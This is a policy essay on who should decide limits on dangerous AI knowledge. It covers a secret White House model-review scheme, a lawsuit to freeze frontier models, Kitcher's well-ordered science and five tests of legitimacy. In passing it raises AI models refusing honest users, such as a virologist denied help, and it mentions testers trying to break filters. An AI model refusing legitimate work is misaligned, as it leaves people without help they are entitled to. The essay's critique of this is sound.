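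Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials showed a draft of the scheme to selected companies on 4 August and did not plan to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from unnamed people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the scheme covers models that have the most advanced abilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define "most advanced" or "risk". Officials from several parts of the government would carry out the reviews. The scheme leaves out open-weight models, although their makers can't withdraw them if a danger emerges later.

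Some secrecy about these reviews makes sense. If officials published their tests of hacking ability, companies could train models to do well on them, and attackers might learn which methods worry the government most. But companies need to know which models the scheme covers, and the public needs to know what officials can demand. Officials could publish those rules without revealing any dangerous method. In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the scheme. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they argued secrecy favours the largest companies, because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

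It is also doubtful that the scheme can be fully voluntary. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers. OpenAI said that this should not become "the long-term default", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, said in July that officials had begun to choose which organisations got early access to the most capable models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. By September the White House wanted to review new American models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

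A company that has just watched the government shut down a rival's best product may not feel free to decline a government request, such as the NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research. Giving oversight to an agency with written powers is one way to reduce this pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put civilians in charge of federal oversight. Congress could then define the agency's job and question its officials in public.

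### What American free-speech law allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government may forbid but doesn't stop a private company from refusing to help. Scientific information is generally protected speech, so to restrict it because of its content, the government must normally have a compelling reason and use the narrowest measure that would work. Judges are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance, which is why the six-month ban on *The Progressive* was so unusual.

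The law gives less protection to someone who knowingly helps a criminal. Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to teach a person how to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the person to use it for a violent crime or knows that the person plans to. In 1997 an appeals court let the relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which had admitted for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals. Because these rules depend on what the speaker knows or intends, they are hard to apply to an AI system that answers millions of strangers. It also isn't settled whether an AI system's answers count as speech. Even if they don't, the Constitution partly protects readers' interest in receiving information.

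Informal pressure can also break the law. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing views the government dislikes. A request to stop a model from criticising the government would be close to such coercion, unlike a request to delay a model for safety tests. Courts have difficulty telling these requests apart when officials make them only in private conversations.

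### Asking a judge

People outside government can also ask a court to intervene. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, Associated Press). Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could one day destroy humanity.

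According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs say the companies broke a California law against unfair business practices, partly by trying to build superintelligence and AI systems that improve themselves. No court had ruled by the day after the plaintiffs filed.

A court has some advantages over the Commerce Department. It hears both sides in public, a judge has to explain the decision, and the loser can appeal. But a judge in one county is badly placed to weigh the dangers of future AI against the medical discoveries it might make. The public did not choose the plaintiffs to speak for it, and they are asking for a very broad order. It would deny people a new model's help with harmless questions as well as dangerous ones, while companies the plaintiffs did not sue could continue their work. AI companies' warnings are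 good evidence that the risk is serious, but they don't show that a complete freeze is the narrowest way to reduce it.

### What informed citizens would choose

The public has the most direct claim to decide, because its members would suffer in a catastrophe and would go without treatments delayed by too much caution. In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Philip Kitcher compares the scientist to an artisan, who makes something of value but should respond to what the community needs. Later in the book he describes *well-ordered science*, a research agenda that informed citizens would choose after deliberating together.

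Kitcher imagines a group of people who represent the range of views in their society. They might have to decide, for example, how much research to support on making viruses more dangerous, and they would do it in stages:

1. Each person begins with their own preferences. One wants better vaccines, and another lives near a laboratory and fears an accident.
2. Experts explain what each line of research could discover and what might follow from it. The citizens revise their preferences in the light of what they have learned.
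3. They explain their preferences to one another and revise them again to take account of other people's needs. The neighbour may learn how many children die of a disease, and the person who wants vaccines may learn about past accidents.
4. They draw up a list of what they want research to achieve and how much each aim matters. If they can't all agree, they vote.
5. Experts estimate how likely each project is to achieve those aims, and a neutral arbitrator deals with disagreements among the experts.
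6. The citizens choose a budget and a set of projects, within moral limits on how scientists may do the work.

In Kitcher's account, science is well ordered if a society's real institutions choose the projects that such citizens would have chosen, carry them out efficiently within the moral limits, and use the results as those citizens would want, even if the citizens never actually meet. He opposes a simple vote on people's uninformed preferences, which he calls "vulgar democracy", and thinks it would neglect basic research whose value takes time to explain.

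The ideal can be hard to use because it is so remote from ordinary politics. Since the meeting is imaginary, a company or a minister can always claim that informed citizens would have agreed with them. A small panel of real people is a better check. In 1976, when Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a pause and appointed a panel of eight residents, none of whom worked in the field. They heard from scientists on both sides for about four months, then unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with slightly stricter precautions than the national rules required. The council wrote their advice into law. One panel can't show that citizens always judge well, but these residents came to understand a technical subject and did not simply give in to fear.

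There has been less deliberation about AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for an AI system and vote on one another's suggestions. Anthropic then trained a small research model to follow the most popular ones. The participants voted online without hearing from experts or questioning each other, so the exercise covered only Kitcher's first stage. It also produced general principles, which don't settle whether a virologist should get help with a particular experiment.

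A majority might also suppress work it finds unwelcome, such as evidence against a popular religious belief or research on a disease that few people get. Kitcher's third stage reduces this danger by making citizens listen to the people who would lose, but the majority may still outvote them. So it matters whether the majority is choosing what to pay for or what to forbid. In the 1990s the US Congress stopped funding a giant particle collider, but physicists used another one near Geneva and in 2012 found the particle they had been looking for. A worldwide ban on the search would have prevented that. A majority may fairly decide how to spend its own taxes, but it should forbid a question only to prevent serious harm to other people.

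The hardest problem is that some dangers can't be debated openly. Discussing Bostrom's imaginary home-made nuclear bomb at a citizens' meeting would spread the idea, which is the same problem Szilard faced.

The public can make the part of the decision that most needs its judgement without learning dangerous details. A panel could consider how many honest scientists a company should be willing to refuse in order to stop one attacker, or whether it should give up help that would save 300 lives to avoid 100 expected deaths. Experts could then apply the panel's answer to particular questions in private. The panel would have to trust the experts to describe the risks honestly, so somebody independent would need to check their work.

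### Five tests of a legitimate decision

Each of the four groups has a weakness that a good procedure can partly correct. A decision about dangerous knowledge is easier to accept if it passes five tests:

- The decision-makers have published their criteria, so people can know in advance what the rules forbid and can see whether they apply to everyone.
- They give reasons in each case, which lets other people find mistakes.
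- Someone who loses help can appeal to a person who did not make the original decision.
- The restriction expires unless somebody renews it, because a danger may turn out to be smaller than people feared.
- Someone with no stake in the outcome reviews the evidence and the results.

| Decision | Published criteria | Reasons | Appeal | Expiry | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium before Asilomar, 1974 | Yes | Yes | No formal route | Yes, after the meeting | No, biologists judged their own field |
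| Cambridge panel, 1976 | Yes, in the city's law | Yes | Through the council and the courts | The pause was temporary | Yes, by residents |
| Fable 5's computer-security filters, 2026 | In outline | Yes | None announced | None, though the company adjusts them | Outside testers checked how well they blocked attacks |
| Order of 12 June 2026 | No | No technical details | Anthropic negotiated, and another company sued | None announced | None published |
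| Review of unreleased models, as reported by September 2026 | No | Only in general terms | Unknown | Up to 30 days for each model | No outside body reported |

The June order did worst, although it came from the body with the strongest democratic claim to decide. Anthropic's filters did better, but the outside testers who tried to break them did not measure whether they treated honest users fairly. If the judge in San Francisco froze AI development, the decision would come with reasons and a right of appeal, but it would still need an end date and a clear statement of what evidence would justify lifting it.

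National security is not a good excuse for failing all five tests. The United States already restricts secret inventions more carefully. A secrecy order on a patent application, like the one George Davida received in 1978, normally lapses after a year unless officials renew it, and the inventor may appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Britain has an independent reviewer of its terrorism laws who can read secret evidence and publishes reports on how the government uses its powers. A reviewer of AI restrictions could likewise read the dangerous details and tell the public whether the restrictions were justified.

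An emergency may leave no time for a hearing, so the government could block a model before one if the order expired quickly. Suppose a law had let Commerce block Fable 5 for three days, then required it to show a judge evidence that the model helped attackers more than models already on the market did. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the order would probably have ended on 15 June instead of 30 June. If Commerce had better evidence, the judge could have extended the order, and suspicions of a political motive would have been weaker.

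A small company that refuses chemistry questions owes its customers little more than a short explanation. A company with hundreds of millions of users should also publish its refusal rates and let an outside body hear complaints. The virologist in Taiwan who could not apply for special access could then have complained to that body.
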